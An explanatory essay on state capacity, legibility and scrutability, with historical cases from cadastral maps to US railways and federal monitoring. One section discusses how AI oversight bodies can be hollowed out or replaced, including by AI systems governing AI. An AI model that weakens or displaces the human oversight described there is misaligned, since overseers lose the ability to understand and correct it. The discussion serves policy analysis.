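# How new information technologies have reshaped state capacity, and what that implies for the bodies that oversee AI

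## What is state capacity, and what has information technology to do with it?

State capacity is a government's ability to make and enforce rules, raise revenue and deliver services. Scholars use the term to explain why one government can collect an income tax or enforce a building code across its whole territory while another, with much the same laws, cannot. Much of that ability depends on information, since officials cannot tax land or punish breaches they do not know about. Tools for recording, sending and sorting information have therefore long shaped what governments could do, from written registers and maps to the railway and the telegraph in the nineteenth century, punched cards and computers in the twentieth, and now artificial intelligence (AI). These tools also changed how governments organised their officials, and how well courts, legislatures and the public could follow what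 those officials did. AI adds a complication because governments are adopting it while trying to oversee the companies that make it.

Definitions of state capacity differ in what they leave out. In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Fukuyama (2013) starts from a government's ability "to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He leaves democracy out of the definition so that he can test whether it goes together with competent government. His colleague Bo Rothstein objected that, by this standard, a ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guard seems to serve a better-governed state than one who can be bribed. Fukuyama sets the objection aside, arguing that nearly all governments share aims such as schooling, health and public safety. Savoia and Sen's *Measurement and evolution of state capacity* instead adopts the definition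 of the economists Besley and Persson, which is the state's institutional capability to carry out policies that benefit households and firms.

Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, also modelled where that capability comes from. Governments invest in tax administration and compliance monitoring (fiscal capacity) and in courts, judges and property registers (legal capacity), and past investments limit what any later government can choose. People's ability to hide income limits how much a government can tax. In the model, a person who goes off the books keeps a fraction 1 − τ of her earnings, where τ stands for fiscal capacity. If she declares her income, she keeps 1 − t, where t is the tax rate, so she declares it only if t ≤ τ. If τ is 0.3, she can keep 70 per cent by hiding her income. A tax rate of 35 per cent would leave her only 65 per cent, so she hides it and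 the government collects nothing from her. Better tax administration raises τ, and therefore the highest rate the government can collect.

In Besley and Persson's model, state capacity never decays. They say that allowing for decay would complicate the algebra without changing their main results. The assumption is reasonable for explaining why rich countries also tax heavily, but it is a very large one for studying public bodies that lose their expertise.

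The sociologist Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, had earlier distinguished two things people mean by a powerful state. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with anyone else. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example of a ruler with despotic power but little infrastructural power is the Red Queen, who can have anyone at hand beheaded but whose subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. Modern democracies have the reverse combination. Their leaders cannot execute a critic, but their tax offices can take a share of income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. Most of the techniques Mann lists behind infrastructural power concern information: literacy, which lets officials send stable messages and store legal obligations, standard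 weights and measures, and faster communication, including the telegraph. Fukuyama says that he too has infrastructural power in mind.

Capacity also varies within a single state, so a strong state may contain a weak regulator. Savoia and Sen list bureaucratic, legal, infrastructural, fiscal and military kinds of capacity. Fukuyama cites work on more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, some of which observers have long recognised as "islands of excellence".

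### Legibility, and what a tax official can do with a map

Legibility is how far a state can observe people, land and activity through standard, comparable records. The term comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), and his best illustration is the cadastral map, a standard map of who owns which plot.

Scott imagines a village, a composite of places he had studied or read about in Southeast Asia. Each family may use certain fields during the main growing season, and every seven years the village redistributes them according to family size. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals on the fields. Fruit on a tree belongs to the family that planted it, and fruit on the ground belongs to whoever picks it up. If the tree falls, the family takes the trunk, the neighbours take the branches and a poorer villager gets the leaves and twigs.

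When a tax official asks who owes what for the field by the river, there is no single answer, though the villagers understand their own arrangements perfectly well. The answer depends on the season, the year and whether he means the crop, the grazing or the trees. He can find out only by asking people who can lower their taxes by misleading him, and what he learns is useless in the next village, where the customs differ.

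A cadastral map lets an official work out each owner's land tax at his desk. Surveyors draw every plot to one scale and number it, and a property register ties each number to the owner who must pay the tax. If lot 212 covers four hectares of second-class soil, and the rate for that class is, say, five francs a hectare, the owner owes twenty francs. The official can also add up the whole district, notice a lot for which nobody has paid, and compare one village with another, because all the surveyors used the same units. (The rules for a Dutch land tax of 1807 required periodic inspection of the surveyors' instruments and a uniform scale of 1:2,880.) When he retires, a successor who has never seen the village can take over using his files.

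The map achieves this by leaving nearly everything out, and it cannot show some property arrangements at all. Households on a large Norwegian farm, for example, held shares in the value of the whole farm, and none owned a particular piece of land. In such cases, Scott observes, the state has generally changed the property system to suit the map. He also argues that grand schemes built on such simplifications tend to fail, but that is separate from how much more the map lets an official do.

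A second term, information capacity, refers to the institutions and practices that produce such records. *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* (Dincecco and Wang, 2022) describes an index that scores countries from 1789 onward on five practices: whether the state ran a census, kept civil registers, kept population registers, had a statistical agency and published statistical yearbooks. Legibility needs a different measure, and one the paper reports is the accuracy of the ages people give in national censuses. A state can have the institutions for keeping records without achieving legibility. Florence had them in 1427, when its government set out to record the name, wealth, residence, landholdings and age of every inhabitant. Scott's later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), counts the attempt a failure, largely because Tuscans guessed its purpose and dragged their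 feet. Before the First World War, Russian reformers redrew village land into tidy farms, but some peasants registered the change and went on farming their old strips. When the war came, officials still did not know how much grain or how many draft animals they could reasonably take, and they ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

### The capital and its distant officials

The cadastral survey was aimed at the government's own officials as well as at villagers. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone who delegates a task (the principal) cannot fully see how the delegate (the agent) carries it out, and the agent has interests of his own. Early modern states mostly taxed whole communities, through local officials. Suppose the capital sets each district's tax bill by the acreage the district reports. An official who reports 8,000 acres where his neighbours plough 10,000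 cuts their bill by a fifth, which pleases them, and he runs little risk because the capital has no other figures. According to Scott, local officials also undercounted the population, hid new commercial profits and exaggerated crop losses after storms.

One remedy is to get information that does not pass through the official, as the survey did. Another is to write rules so detailed that he has little discretion, meaning room to decide a case by his own judgement. The central government can also choose people whose training and professional pride keep them honest when nobody is looking. Fukuyama thinks the right mixture depends on who fills the posts. Tight rules suit an agency full of incompetent political appointees, but they cripple one staffed by professionals, who need freedom to experiment. He also objects that the principal-agent model treats officials as mere tools, whereas in a good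 bureaucracy authority often flows upward, from people who know the subject to the politicians who nominally command them. That seems right about good bureaucracies, but it makes the problem worse, because the more an agent knows, the harder it is for a principal to tell whether to believe him.

### Scrutability, or seeing the state from outside

Scrutability is how far outsiders can understand what a government body did, why, and who is responsible. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) uses the word for "something like the inverse" of Scott's legibility, which concerns what officials can see of society. Caputo divides scrutability in two. Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can follow the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision, and responsibility scrutability is whether they can identify the official or institution that made it.

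A woman who is denied a disability benefit may need both an explanation of the decision and someone to hold responsible for it. If the letter carries a minister's name but no reasons, she knows whom to blame but not what went wrong. If the department publishes its scoring formula but no office admits to having set the weights, she can follow the calculation but has nobody to argue with. Even full scrutability would not get her the money, but Caputo treats it as a precondition of accountability, since a court or a legislature can hardly correct what it cannot understand. American law has tried for more than a century to secure scrutability through records, reasons and disclosure.

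Making a society more legible to the state can make the state harder for its people to scrutinize. In the Mekong Delta under French rule, a new system of title deeds made land legible to administrators but baffled most cultivators, who could not read the documents and could no longer tell what officials were doing. The Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters who acted as intermediaries could make fortunes, and a few became landlords of whole villages whose inhabitants believed they had cleared free land.

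### Oversight bodies and what can become of them

An AI oversight body is a public institution whose job is to observe, test or constrain the development of AI. It might examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), require companies to report accidents, write safety rules, or stop a release, though a particular body may hold only one of these powers. Its position toward the companies is roughly that of the tax official toward the village, because the information it needs is on their premises, in a form that insiders follow easily and newcomers do not. To the legislature and the public, the body is itself the distant official, because they have given it a task that they cannot perform and cannot easily judge.

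New technology can strengthen an overseer, hollow it out or replace it. The difference is easier to see in an older kind of inspectorate than in AI oversight, such as a hypothetical office that certifies steam boilers just as manufacturers begin to fit them with electronic controls.

The office is strengthened if it can observe and enforce more by its own means than before. For example, it might hire control engineers, build a test rig, find a fault that the manufacturer had not reported, and order a repair. Such a discovery would be evidence that the office had become stronger, while a larger budget or more reports from manufacturers would not be enough.

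A hollowed-out office keeps its legal powers but depends on others for the knowledge needed to use them. An inspector may still have the power to refuse a certificate, but if only the manufacturer's staff can read the controller's logs, in practice he refuses when they tell him to. This is hard to see from outside because the law hasn't changed. The test is whether the inspector could contradict the manufacturer, and on what evidence. Scott's essay compares an outsider in unfamiliar country to someone guided by a local tracker. With no other way to navigate, the outsider is open to manipulation. An office can buy instruments or advice without being hollowed out, as long as it can check what it buys. Automation can also hollow out an office, without any manufacturer, if staff stop exercising the judgement that a program now supplies. The law article *The Automated Administrative State* treats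 this as a question of legitimacy, because agencies that automate give up the expertise that justified having them.

An office has been replaced when a firm, another part of government or a machine performs its function. For example, manufacturers might certify their own boilers, the ministry of industry might take over the inspections, or a program might read the sensor data and the inspector sign whatever it produces. The office may still formally exist, so the test is who or what decides the case. Replacement by machine is now plausible in AI oversight. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that people already use advanced AI systems to help govern AI and will probably delegate more to them, at the risk of being unable to understand the systems' decisions or tell whether those decisions serve their interests.

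A single body can be in different conditions at once, such as stronger at testing but hollow at enforcement. A hollowed-out office is presumably also easier to replace, since little besides habit and the law protects it.

### Two questions to keep apart

Whether a technology strengthens the state is a separate question from whether it strengthens those who oversee the state, or an industry, though the two are easily confused. Fukuyama complains that his discipline has studied the institutions that check power and neglected the state, which accumulates and uses it. Work on state capacity does the reverse. In Besley and Persson's model, for example, legal capacity protects people's property from other private persons, and the model assumes that the government does not seize it. A country's score on that measure could therefore rise while its courts became less able to restrain its ministers.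 Dincecco and Wang acknowledge this problem when they warn that a high-capacity state can also act despotically.

The answers may also change with time, because rulers rarely remain the only users of a technique. Mann's example is writing, which began inside the Mesopotamian state, where scribes in temple storehouses recorded property and debts. For a long time it supported despotic government. By about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets and parchment had spread it to traders, village priests and small trading peoples, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Statistics likewise began as an instrument of government and became a method that any large corporation could use. But Mann also found techniques moving from firms to states, as when the Soviet state ran its communications, surveillance and accounts by methods similar to those that capitalist firms in the West had pioneered.

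## Does a state that sees more govern better?

Cadastral maps, which record property boundaries, help officials tax land, but it is harder to show that governments with better records govern better in general. Researchers who treat high tax revenue as evidence of good records assume the link they are trying to test, so they need separate measures of how much a state knows and how well it governs.

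### Measuring what a state can see

In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020) developed the index of five record-keeping practices that Dincecco and Wang describe. They treat state capacity as the strength of the link between a policy and its intended outcome. Nobody can observe that link directly, so they measure a resource that strengthens it. They chose information because governments need it for almost everything they do, from conscription to schooling.

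The team used a method that examiners use to infer a pupil's ability from questions of unequal difficulty, because a simple count of practices would treat each one as equally good evidence. In the model, each country has an unobserved level of information capacity, θ. Each practice has a difficulty, β, and a number, λ, for how sharply it separates high-capacity states from low-capacity ones. The chance that a country has adopted a practice is 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(θ − β))). In an earlier version covering only three practices, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) estimated β at 0.28 for a statistical agency, 0.47 for a census and 0.87 for a yearbook. With their values of λ, a country at θ = 0.5 has about a 77 per cent chance of having an agency, 52 per cent of having held a census and 20 per cent of publishing a yearbook.

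Across the 85 states in the sample, information capacity rose over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Sweden, Austria, France, Germany and Britain reached high levels early. Information capacity also fell at times. France closed its statistical bureau in 1812 and did not reopen it until 1833, and many countries' scores dropped around the Second World War, when governments postponed censuses. Richer countries scored higher throughout. In the nineteenth century, every state at the top of the scale was undemocratic. The 2020 version finds that extending the vote was associated with higher information capacity, but more intense political competition was not.

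None of this shows that the high scorers governed better, and the team deliberately left policy results out of the index. Some governments' scores may also be too high. New Latin American states adopted the census partly because it made them look like modern nations to foreign powers, and a government that founds a statistical office for that reason may learn little from it.

### Ages, taxes and free riders

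The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang argue in a 2017 article in the *Journal of Politics* that legibility helps a government by curbing free-riding. Suppose a hundred households each pay 10 francs towards a road, and each gets 15 francs' worth of use from it. A household that keeps its 10 francs loses only about 15 centimes' worth of use, so every household is tempted not to pay, and if none of them pays there is no road. A register of households and what each owes lets officials find and fine those that have not paid.

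The article uses Sweden as its historical example, according to Knowt's study notes on it, *Legibility and State Capacity*. Royal bailiffs began listing peasant households for tax around 1540, surveyors started on some 12,000 land maps in 1628, and a church law of 1686 made the clergy keep tax lists of their parishioners. Between 1690 and 1873, the Crown could use taxes in kind to support an army of about 1.5 per cent of the population, a higher share than in several larger powers.

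Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, use age to compare the reach of states because nearly every census records it. People learn their exact age when officials keep asking for it, at school enrolment or conscription, and they can check it if they hold a birth certificate. In Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s, a woman's exact age began to matter only when the authorities required proof of it to register a marriage. People who don't know their age tend to guess a round number, so a census of such people shows too many aged 30 or 35.

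The Myers index measures this heaping. If everyone reports their age correctly, about 10 per cent of ages should end in each digit. Suppose 20 per cent of ages end in 0, 20 per cent in 5, and 7.5 per cent in each of the other eight digits. The gaps from 10 per cent add up to 40, and the index is half of that, 20. (The actual calculation averages over several age ranges to allow for mortality.) The index runs from 0 to 90. Canada scored 0.18 in 1991 and Pakistan 45.67 in 1973.

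Knowt's notes also summarize the results, which draw on 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. In twelve countries, a province one standard deviation more legible than another in the same country collected between 0.10 and 0.32 standard deviations more income tax, depending on the statistical model. In comparisons of up to 111 countries, more legible states had lower infant mortality, higher adult literacy and more children in primary school. For Kenya, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in legibility is associated with about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

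Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive and do not claim causation. The schooling results look especially weak as causal evidence, because people who have been to school are better at working out their age. A good school system could therefore produce both the literate population and the accurate census. A growing literature uses the same heaping to measure numeracy (A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, *Rethinking Age-Heaping*, 2016). Lee and Zhang compared each tax figure with legibility a year earlier to guard against reverse causation, but a year is very short for traits that change over generations.

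A state can also see people without governing them well. In their 2013 paper, Lee and Zhang use age heaping to measure state presence, meaning how often people run into the state's officials and rules, which they distinguish from state capacity. Their example of high presence and low capacity is Italy, where people bribe the inspector and hide income because they cannot ignore the authorities.

### Chile, Argentina and the order of events

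If states need information to collect taxes, they should acquire the information first. vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, tested that idea with statistics on recent decades and with the histories of Chile and Argentina. Using Lee and Zhang's measure of legibility for 1980 to 2010, they found that a country one standard deviation more legible than another collected more tax, by about 3.1 percentage points of national income, after adjusting for wealth, democracy, population density and terrain. Without those adjustments, the difference was 6.5 points.

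The remaining half still rests on comparisons between countries. The study allowed for changes common to each decade but did not follow the same country as its legibility rose or fell, so any lasting difference between, say, Denmark and Bolivia could explain part of the result. It also found no significant link with personal income tax, which surprised the researchers. This gap is awkward because an income tax needs more information about individuals than almost any other tax. The researchers suggest that it raises too little in poorer countries, and has become too low and flat since the 1980s, for a link to show.

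The order of events in Chile fits the argument well. The census of the 1830s reached only about half of the country's administrative units, and a survey of rural property registered some 12,000 holdings. The government set up a statistics office in 1843, and from 1869 it sent inspectors round the country to standardise how local officials gathered data. A new land survey, completed in 1874, covered urban property for the first time, and the government used it to tax that property in 1878. It added an inheritance tax that year and an income tax the next. By 1883 these three taxes together were the state's third-largest source of revenue, though the government dropped them once nitrate exports began to bring in large sums.

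The order of events in Argentina supports the argument less clearly. Tax revenue rose from 2 per cent of national income in 1864 to 5 per cent in the early 1870s, but the national statistics office, founded in 1864, consisted of a director, three officials and a concierge, and it closed in 1875. The country had also just reunified and was exporting more, which brought in customs duties regardless of the statisticians' work. The alcohol tax of the 1890s is better evidence, because the finance ministry used monthly figures on production, consumption and stocks to work out the effects of its rate increases.

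vom Hau and colleagues argue that revenue cannot have been what made the information possible, since the early statistical offices cost so little. They add that the offices depended on powerful people who wanted the figures for themselves. Chile's big landowners at first feared that statistics would lead to taxes, then decided that better figures would steady commodity prices, and pressed officials to collect more. Argentine industrialists cooperated less readily. The census of 1895 counted their factories accurately but had poor data on what the factories produced or owned.

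Both countries are success stories. The comparison includes no state that gathered good information but failed to tax, and none that taxed well without such information, so it cannot show that information made the difference.

### What the record leaves out

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* is the best-known case against the idea that seeing more means governing better. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

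1. A record keeps only the features that its makers need.
2. Officials who govern from a distance act on the record, and if they have enough power they change the world to match it.
3. Some of what the record left out turns out to matter, and often the local people knew it.
4. So schemes designed from the record tend to fail.

Scott's example is scientific forestry, which officials developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The treasury wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield each year, so assistants walked through a sample plot and hammered a nail into every trunk, using a different colour for each of five tree sizes. Because they started with a known number of nails, they could count the trees of each size from the nails left over. Foresters then drew up tables of how much wood a standard tree would contain at a given age on a given soil, which they could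 use to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

The tables left out nearly everything else, including that villagers grazed animals in the forest and gathered fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and firewood there. At that stage the omission did little harm, because driving nails into the trees didn't stop villagers from using the forest.

The harm came when foresters began to make forests that resembled the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and the mixed old trees and planted Norway spruce, all of one age, in straight rows. The new forests were easy to measure, manage and sell, and the first generation of trees grew very well because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up over centuries. The second generation did much worse, and Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 per cent of its yield within two or three generations. Without undergrowth and dead wood, the soil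 lost its source of nutrients, and trees of a single species and age were more vulnerable to pests and storms. Foresters eventually put up nest boxes for woodpeckers and brought in ant colonies to replace what they had removed.

The story supports the first three premises, but it doesn't show that measuring was a mistake, because the replanting caused the damage. The estimate of the loss also relies on foresters' grading of land by yield, the same kind of record that had misled them.

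It is unclear how far such stories generalise. The political scientist David Laitin complained in his review of the book that Scott could choose confirming cases from the whole of history. Scott also claims less than his reputation suggests. He accepts that states need central records for tasks such as vaccination. In his account, the worst disasters also required planners with boundless confidence in their designs, a government ready to impose them by force, and a society too weak to resist.

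### Can both be right?

Lee and Zhang's claim that registers help governments collect taxes and Scott's claim that a forest planned from timber tables decays can both be true. They would conflict only if a government with more information had to act on its records alone.

Li, Liu and Ma (2026) studied local gazetteers, the encyclopedias that officials and scholars compiled about their own regions, in 267 prefectures of imperial China between 960 and 1911. They find that the gazetteers helped the state extend its power and infrastructure into the localities, and that this effect came from rich, concrete entries on what was peculiar to each place. Scott thinks central records throw away much the same kind of detail. The finding is about the state's reach, though, and is little evidence of whether the inhabitants welcomed it.

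Colonial Mexico provides some of the better evidence on cause and effect. In the sixteenth century, miners there adopted the patio process, which uses mercury to extract silver from ore. The Crown controlled the supply of mercury, so its officials could estimate a refiner's silver output from his mercury purchases. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) finds that the Crown then came to rule mining districts directly, through royal officials rather than through local elites, more than it did other districts, and that it invested more there in gathering information. The paper proposes that a ruler who can check what a district produces no longer needs to buy the cooperation of its elites, and that a ruler with his own officials in place has more use for a census.

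Because the technique affected mining districts and not others, this comparison is much stronger than one between whole countries. But the patio process also made poorer ores worth refining, so the Crown may have wanted closer control simply because there was more silver to tax. At most, the comparison establishes that information strengthened the Crown's hold on its own intermediaries.

Evidence from France is a reason not to expect more than that. The Napoleonic land survey, begun to share taxes more equally after the Revolution, took some forty years. *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Degrave, 2024) tracks it across 2,697 cantons (small administrative districts) and finds that it had little effect on how much tax the state could raise. In the long run, though, the areas that the central government surveyed collected more than those surveyed after 1815, when the work passed to local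 control. The published version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), suggests that the benefits may stay local when political conditions are unstable.

The survey's purpose explains part of the French result. A survey can shift the tax burden from an overtaxed village to an undertaxed one without raising total revenue, and the overtaxed village might well consider that better government. But the difference between central and local surveys suggests that who gathers the information matters, as well as how much they gather. A state's records of its own services may have even less effect. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared government databases of schools and clinics, and his preliminary answer to what happens when a school or clinic becomes legible is "not much".

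Scott's critics also point out that people whom the state cannot see are not necessarily freer. Equitable Growth's *What can the state see?* gives the example of Anoup, a tenant in the sixth-century Roman empire whose family had depended for generations on a great landowning house. The emperor Justinian wanted tenants and landlords bound by contracts that he could enforce, but Anoup's landlord preferred that the emperor stay far away. Being invisible to the emperor left Anoup at the landlord's mercy, and he does not seem to have felt freer for it.

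There is fairly good evidence, much of it correlational, that better information helps a central government collect taxes and control its intermediaries. The evidence that it improves people's lives is weaker.

### Tracking instead of classifying

Scott's planners had to simplify what they recorded, because a clerk with a ledger can handle only a few columns. Computers have loosened that limit. Fourcade and Gordon argue in *Learning Like a State* that governments are moving to a new way of ruling, which they call dataism. A dataist state records events such as hospital visits, police stops and commuting trips and uses software to find patterns in them, instead of sorting people into broad categories decided in advance. On their account, a government no longer has to simplify society to make it legible.

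That would answer part of Scott's objection. A forester with sensors on every tree and in the soil might have noticed that mixed stands did better, even if nobody had thought to record undergrowth. Detailed records can also keep some of the local particulars that made the Chinese gazetteers useful.

But records of events leave things out too. A hospital database omits the illnesses for which people stayed at home. A police database contains the stops that officers chose to make, so software trained on it reflects both crime and where officers patrol. Fourcade and Gordon note that governments record most about the people they already supervise or care for, such as prisoners, children and the poor. They also distinguish holding a government accountable for the decisions it makes with its data from holding it accountable for which data it collects. Companies that track people closely make similar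 mistakes. AEI, a Washington think tank, has collected examples, including a man who kept seeing Instagram advertisements for trousers he had already bought.

Tracking also does not stop officials from acting on the record alone, and it may tempt them to, since a detailed record is easier to mistake for the whole truth than a crude one. A government that tracks outcomes can at least discover its errors sooner, provided the outcomes arrive quickly. Fourcade and Gordon doubt that dataism can help much with problems that develop so slowly that current data are no longer relevant by the time the problems appear. The spruce forests were a problem of that kind, because the figures looked good for most of a century.

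## Did the railway and the telegraph strengthen central government?

A government can learn about its taxpayers from land registers and censuses, but not what its own officials are doing. In the early nineteenth century, the United States government depended on customs collectors and land agents who worked days or weeks of travel from Washington. Some collectors undervalued imports to attract ships to their ports, because more ships brought them more fees. The collector at New York from 1829 to 1838 took an estimated $1 million or more through embezzlement and bribes. Land Office inspectors usually visited each branch only once a year, which left officials plenty of time to hide misconduct.

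Long distances make the principal-agent problem harder, and railways and telegraphs made distance matter less. *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026), the fullest study of what followed, concludes that faster travel to Washington spread federal offices across the country and changed the kind of people who worked in them.

### Friends of the administration

Because Washington could not easily check on distant officials, it appointed people it trusted. In 1837 the First Comptroller, a senior Treasury official, wrote that the only reliable safeguard against fraud was "the heart and conscience" of the person handling the money. The novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne, who became surveyor of a Massachusetts customs district in 1846, asked the Treasury to replace two inspectors he thought incompetent with two "firm friends of the administration".

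The sociologist Max Weber called this kind of government patrimonial, meaning that rulers appoint officials for their loyalty and dismiss them at will. A bureaucracy appoints officials on merit and manages their careers by fixed rules. Mastrorocco and Teso treat patronage as a sensible response to poor monitoring, but see two drawbacks. A government can open only as many offices as it has trusted people to fill, and each new administration replaces the old staff with its own, so the offices lose their experience.

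Suppose a new customs office would bring in $5,000 a year more than it costs to run. A dishonest collector would steal all of it, and inspecting him often enough to stop him would cost $6,000. The government will open the office only if someone in Washington knows a local man he trusts. If a railway cuts the cost of inspection to $3,000, the office is worth opening even with a stranger in charge.

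### Measuring distance in hours

Every two years the government published a register of its employees, with their names, birthplaces, jobs, workplaces and pay. Mastrorocco and Teso digitised the volumes from 1817 to 1905, a total of 15,801 pages, and followed 304,441 people through them. They left out the army, the courts and the Post Office, whose staff lists were enormous and gave little detail. The workforce they counted grew from 917 people in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. Until 1859, only about 15 per cent of counties had any of these employees.

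For each decade, the two economists calculated the quickest route from Washington to the centre of every county by stagecoach, boat and train. They assumed that trains ran at 13 miles an hour in 1830 and 37 in 1900. By 1900 the average journey took roughly 30 per cent of the time it had taken in 1820. They used travel time as a proxy for the cost of monitoring, because somebody had to make the journey. In 1851, for example, the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect custom houses and report back. An appraiser in a typical district needed about 148 hours of non-stop travel to visit every office and return to Washington with the railways of 1850, and would have needed half that with the railways of 1890.

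But a railway also brings trade. A county with a new line grows richer, so it has more to tax and wants more public services, and the government might open an office there even if inspection had become no easier. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore control for the amount of track in each county and for its market access, a measure of how cheaply it could trade with populous places elsewhere. The remaining differences in travel time come from railways that companies built in other counties on the way to Washington.

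Medina and Adams counties in Ohio, for example, gained no track between 1840 and 1860, and distant railways improved their market access almost equally. But the journey to Washington shortened by 20 per cent for Medina and 4 per cent for Adams in the 1840s, then by 33 per cent for Medina and 48 per cent for Adams in the 1850s. If monitoring matters, the likelihood of having a federal office should have risen more in Medina in the 1840s and more in Adams in the 1850s.

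The economists also checked travel times to eight other cities, including New York, Chicago and San Francisco. If quick journeys spread federal offices simply by bringing business, a quicker journey to New York should have done so too, but only the journey to Washington made a difference. Counties also did not gain offices in the decade before their journeys shortened.

These checks are better at ruling out trade as an explanation than lobbying. A quicker journey to Washington also made it easier for a county's politicians to go there and ask for federal jobs, and members of Congress regularly recommended constituents for posts. But lobbying would not explain why the staff of well-connected offices also became less dependent on patronage.

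### What shorter journeys changed

Controlling for local track and market access cut the estimated effect of travel time by about half, so much of the simple correlation probably reflected economic growth. The remaining effect was still large. When travel time fell by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale), the chance that a county had a federal presence rose by 10 percentage points, about a third of the average chance.

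Mastrorocco and Teso also estimated that if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been 7.3 percentage points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points, or 404 counties, lower in 1900. The actual share was about 60 per cent in 1900, and by this estimate shorter journeys account for roughly a third of the rise since 1859.

A presence means at least one employee, so these figures measure how widely the government had spread and are weak evidence of what it could do in each place. According to Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024), an account of the research from Teso's then university, geographic expansion made up nearly 30 per cent of the government's growth from the 1860s onward. The rest came from new functions and larger offices.

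If monitoring was the reason, quicker journeys should have mattered most for jobs where cheating was easiest, and the evidence fits that. Counties closer to Washington in travel time gained managers and clerks, whose work was hard to judge from outside. They did not gain significantly more manual workers, whom the government often paid by the day or even by the drill hole.

The evidence on departments only partly supports the argument that quicker inspection helped government offices spread. Tax offices spread as journeys shortened, which makes sense because the revenue from a cargo depended on the customs officer's valuation, and nobody in Washington could see the cargo. Shorter journeys had no significant effect on offices of the War, Navy and Interior departments. Mastrorocco and Teso attribute this to these departments providing public goods, whose results are easier to observe. But the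 Interior Department included the Land Office, one of their own examples of frequent fraud on the frontier, so by their argument quicker inspection should have made a difference there too.

Staffing also changed in the counties that had federal offices. Managers and clerks were more likely to keep their posts where Washington was easier to reach. Their two-year turnover averaged about 60 per cent, and was 10 points higher in counties one standard deviation further from Washington in travel time. Manual workers' turnover showed no such pattern. The same extra travel time roughly doubled the share of employees who had the same surname as a colleague, a sign that officials were hiring relatives. But unrelated people can share a surname, and the economists call this result only suggestive.

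The hiring of Southerners is a more interesting test, because the Civil War gave Washington reason to distrust a large group of people. Before the war, the government already employed fewer people born in the future Confederate states than born elsewhere, by about 0.1 per 1,000 inhabitants. By 1869 the gap was about 0.4, and it stayed there for decades. Yet when travel time to a county fell by one standard deviation, the Southern-born share of its federal workers rose by 14 percentage points, compared with an average share of 26 per cent. There was no such relationship before 1861. Railways might also have put more Southerners in reach of federal jobs by moving people around, but that would presumably have happened before the war too.

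Mastrorocco and Teso infer monitoring from these patterns. They did not count inspections or thefts, and they leave the effect of monitoring on local offices' performance to later research. They do establish that the central government reached further and relied less on personal trust.

### Why closer supervision meant more delegation

Mastrorocco and Teso found that Washington delegated more decisions to its local offices once it could reach them quickly. They compared counties with the same number of federal workers and looked at whether at least one of those workers held a managerial post, such as chief clerk or head of a local office. On average, 32 per cent of counties had one. A fall of one standard deviation in travel time raised the chance by 39 per cent, to about 44 per cent.

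The result to expect depends on why distance was a problem. If a customs officer struggled to decide how to tax an unfamiliar cargo because he couldn't get advice in time, a faster connection would let him send the hard cases to experts in Washington, and his office would need fewer managers of its own. Economists who model organisations as ways of solving problems, and leave out dishonesty, predict this.

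Or perhaps Washington could not tell whether a distant official was honest, and so was reluctant to give him any important decisions. Once an inspector could arrive within days and go through the books, Washington could leave decisions to the official and correct him if he abused that power. This second explanation predicts more delegation, which is what happened.

The economists concede that easier problem-solving, the first explanation, could also have led the government to open offices in more places. They claim only that monitoring was an important factor. Their strongest evidence for that claim is about delegation, because the two explanations make opposite predictions about it.

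However, this measure of delegation relies on job titles. A chief clerk whom Washington inspects every month may have less freedom than an official with a lower title whom it inspects once a year. The register shows that more counties had managers, but not how much discretion those managers had. They may have used their formal authority more cautiously when an inspector could appear at short notice.

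### The technology or the reform?

Congress introduced hiring by merit into the federal government with the Pendleton Act of 1883. A historian might therefore credit reformers with the change from patronage to bureaucracy and regard the railway as a coincidence.

The timing counts against giving the Act most of the credit. Turnover rose until the late 1850s and then declined. When the presidency changed parties in 1861, 72 per cent of employees left, compared with 55 per cent in the transition of 1869, fourteen years before the Act. Mastrorocco and Teso (2023) point to this early decline in the working-paper version of *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*. The Act also covered only a small share of posts at first. Reform may well have mattered more later, because turnover fell from 44–48 per cent in the transitions of 1885 to 1893 to 35 per cent in 1897.

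The Civil War is a more serious rival explanation. It shifted power from the states to the federal government and left debts that the government had to pay through taxation. But the war and the Act affected the whole country, and the main results come from comparing counties in the same year. A national event can't easily explain why the government grew more in counties whose journey to Washington had shortened, unless it also affected those counties more. Mastrorocco and Teso dropped the counties the war had affected most, and the results held. The Act may still have affected the better-connected counties more, if merit hiring came first to offices there.

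The railway's effect also depended on earlier administrative decisions. The Treasury had employed special agents to inspect custom houses since the 1840s and added the eight appraisers in 1851, but great distances kept their inspections from working well. The most likely explanation is that the railway made this existing system of inspection effective.

### A train can carry an inspector

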